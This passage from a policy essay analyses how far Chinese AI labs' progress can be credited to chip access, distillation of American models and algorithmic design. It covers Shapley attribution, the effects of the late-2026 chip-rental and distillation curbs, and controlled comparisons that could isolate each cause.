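better communication: (log 1 + log 2) / 2 = 0.15

The logarithms are to base 10, so a tenfold saving counts as 1. The sparse design gets about 85 percent of the credit and communication about 15 percent.

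The rule's advantages are that the shares always add up to the whole, a cause that never changes the result gets no share, and two causes with identical effects get equal shares. It also prevents anyone from shifting the credit by choosing the order in which the causes are counted.

But even for the same lab, the result still depends on how the analyst sets up the problem. Averaging the units of chip time saved, instead of their logarithms, gives the sparse design 94 percent and communication 6 percent. The shares also change if the analyst counts the sparse design as two causes, the experts and the router, neither of which saves anything without the other. Communication then helps only in the one-third of orders where it comes last, so its share drops from 15 to 10 percent.

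A Shapley share also doesn't measure what would happen if a government removed one cause. In the example, chip time would double from 10 to 20 without better communication and rise tenfold to 100 without the sparse design. Multiplied together, those effects come to a factor of 20, which is more than the total tenfold saving. An official deciding whether to restrict one thing needs to know the effect of removing it and has little use for its share.

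Applying the rule to DeepSeek would take far more information than anyone has. Hardware access, vendor help, algorithmic innovation and distillation can be present or absent in 16 combinations, and outsiders have seen only one. The Moolenaar letter, for example, doesn't compare training speeds with and without Nvidia's help. Some of the missing combinations are also hard to define. A source in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI hadn't launched ChatGPT. If the comparison were with a world without American ideas, American labs would deserve credit for nearly everything DeepSeek has done with language models.

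The causes also influence one another. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that a shortage of chips and good data led some Chinese labs to distil Claude instead of building their own infrastructure. If so, tighter chip controls increase distillation, and part of distillation's contribution is a response to the controls. Distillation also needs chips, since a lab must first build a capable student model. IFP's calculation leaves out these effects by treating distillation as a fixed multiple of compute, a simplification that is probably inaccurate for a lab with very few chips.

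### The curbs of late 2026

In the second half of 2026, Chinese labs lost some of their access to both rented chips and American models. That looks like a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that shows what happens when a cause weakens. But several other things changed at about the same time:

- Anthropic and OpenAI moved to close a weakness, found in August, that had exposed their models' hidden reasoning, and stepped up their detection of distillation.
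- The American rule on remote access to chips took effect on November 19.
- American labs released stronger models, including Claude Fable 5.2.
- On November 4, Epoch AI published a new statistical method for its Capabilities Index. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis also changed its own index that autumn.
- Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards during the year to use for AI, according to 80,000 Hours, which partly offset the lost chips.

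Reports of trouble at Chinese labs soon followed, several of them collected in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Reuters reported that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. Bloomberg found unused computing capacity in Asian data centres, which suggests the new rule had driven customers away. The Information reported that DeepSeek was struggling with American labs' efforts to hide their models' reasoning. Tom's Hardware concluded that the lag of three to six months could grow to as many as nine.

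The nine-month figure is a projection, and a rise that fast would be hard to explain. On a fixed set of tests, the capability lag can grow by at most one month per month, because the best Chinese model doesn't get worse. The estimate of three to six months dates from September, so even from the top of that range, the lag could reach nine months by early December only if Chinese labs made no progress for three months. But Moonshot released Kimi K3.1-Pro in November. In the article's most direct measurement, Epoch AI compared Zhipu's GLM 5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 and found a gap of six to seven months, about the same as the long-run average.

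Newer American models also complicate the comparison. Tom's Hardware argues that Claude Fable 5.2 has probably widened the gap. It did widen the difference in scores on Artificial Analysis's index, where Fable has 65 and Kimi K3.1-Pro has 47. But a new American model doesn't immediately change the capability lag, because the date when American models first reached Kimi's level stays the same. The lag grows later if American labs keep improving faster than Chinese ones, which could happen without any curbs.

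Artificial Analysis also revised its index to include more tests, such as one for how often a model makes things up. Chinese models did somewhat worse on the added tests, so part of their apparent decline comes from the change in tests. Researchers could correct for this by scoring old and new models on the same version of the index.

The rental rule was also too recent to have had much effect on the models available in early December. A large training run takes two or three months, so most of those models had probably finished pre-training before November 19. The curbs on distillation could affect models sooner, because labs use American models' answers mainly in post-training, but labs could still use the data they had already collected.

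The curbs on distillation may not have worked fully, either. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that the success rate of attempts to recover hidden reasoning in the company's internal tests fell from 54 percent with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra. That result doesn't cover what a model shows openly. ChinaTalk notes that labs can still train on the code a model writes and the actions it takes, which matter most in programming. In *Countering Model Distillation* (2026), RAND doubts that technical measures alone will remove the incentive to distil. While American labs were tightening their defences, distillation was still spreading from research into industry in China, according to the Reuters review in The Straits Times. If the lag barely changed, it could be because distillation matters little or because Chinese labs were still doing a lot of it.

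The curbs' effect also depends on what would have happened without them. The AI Security Institute's figures suggest that the lag was shrinking before the curbs, and as late as August 20, Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) reported on a Bloomberg analysis of America's narrowing lead. If the lag would otherwise have kept shrinking, even a constant lag could mean that the curbs were working. Zhipu's delay is probably the best evidence of an effect so far, because Reuters linked it to a particular shortage. But it is only one company's schedule, and a lab may find it easier to blame a lack of chips than problems with its model.

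### Comparisons that would isolate one cause

A controlled experiment is the most direct way to measure what distillation adds, and OpenAI has run one on the narrower question of how much a teacher model's hidden reasoning adds to a student model's cybersecurity skills. Every student started from the same pretrained model. Some learned only from what users can normally see, which is the teacher's answers, reasoning summaries and tool use, while others also got its exact reasoning. Measuring the full effect of distillation would require another student that got the same amount of further training but no data from an American model.

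ByteDance gave up distilling other companies' models in July 2026, so its progress can be compared with Alibaba's. If ByteDance's models then fell further behind Alibaba's, giving up distillation would be a likely reason, especially before mid-November, while both companies could still rent chips abroad. But American labs' stronger defences would also have affected Alibaba during those months, so the comparison would probably understate the value of distillation. Zhang Yiming's doubts about distillation may not have been ByteDance's only motive for stopping. According to AI Under Heaven, The Information reported that the company wanted to avoid angering the White House.

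Researchers could also compare skills within the same model. CNAS (2026) explains that a developer can target specific skills by choosing what to ask the teacher model and how often. If distillation matters, Chinese models should be closest to American ones in the skills they copied most. ChinaTalk finds that pattern in programming, the main target of several campaigns that Anthropic described. But reinforcement learning is also unusually effective in programming, because software can check whether a program works. A better test would compare two skills that are equally easy to check but that the labs copied to different degrees.

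For chips, the most useful comparison in 2027 would be between labs that relied on foreign data centres and labs with enough chips inside China. The American defences against distillation affect both groups, so a difference that appears only after November 19 would point to the rental rule. Both groups are small, so one unusually good or bad model could decide the result. It would also help to know how many chips each lab rented, but neither the labs nor the cloud companies publish this.

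The interaction between model design and communication would be much easier to measure. A lab could train a dense and a sparse model to the same quality on H800s, each with and without overlapping communication and calculation, and record the chip time. Measurements from those four runs would replace the invented numbers in the table above. DeepSeek has published much of the code needed, and the models could be small. The results might not hold at V3's size, though, because chips spend more time exchanging data when a model is spread over more machines.
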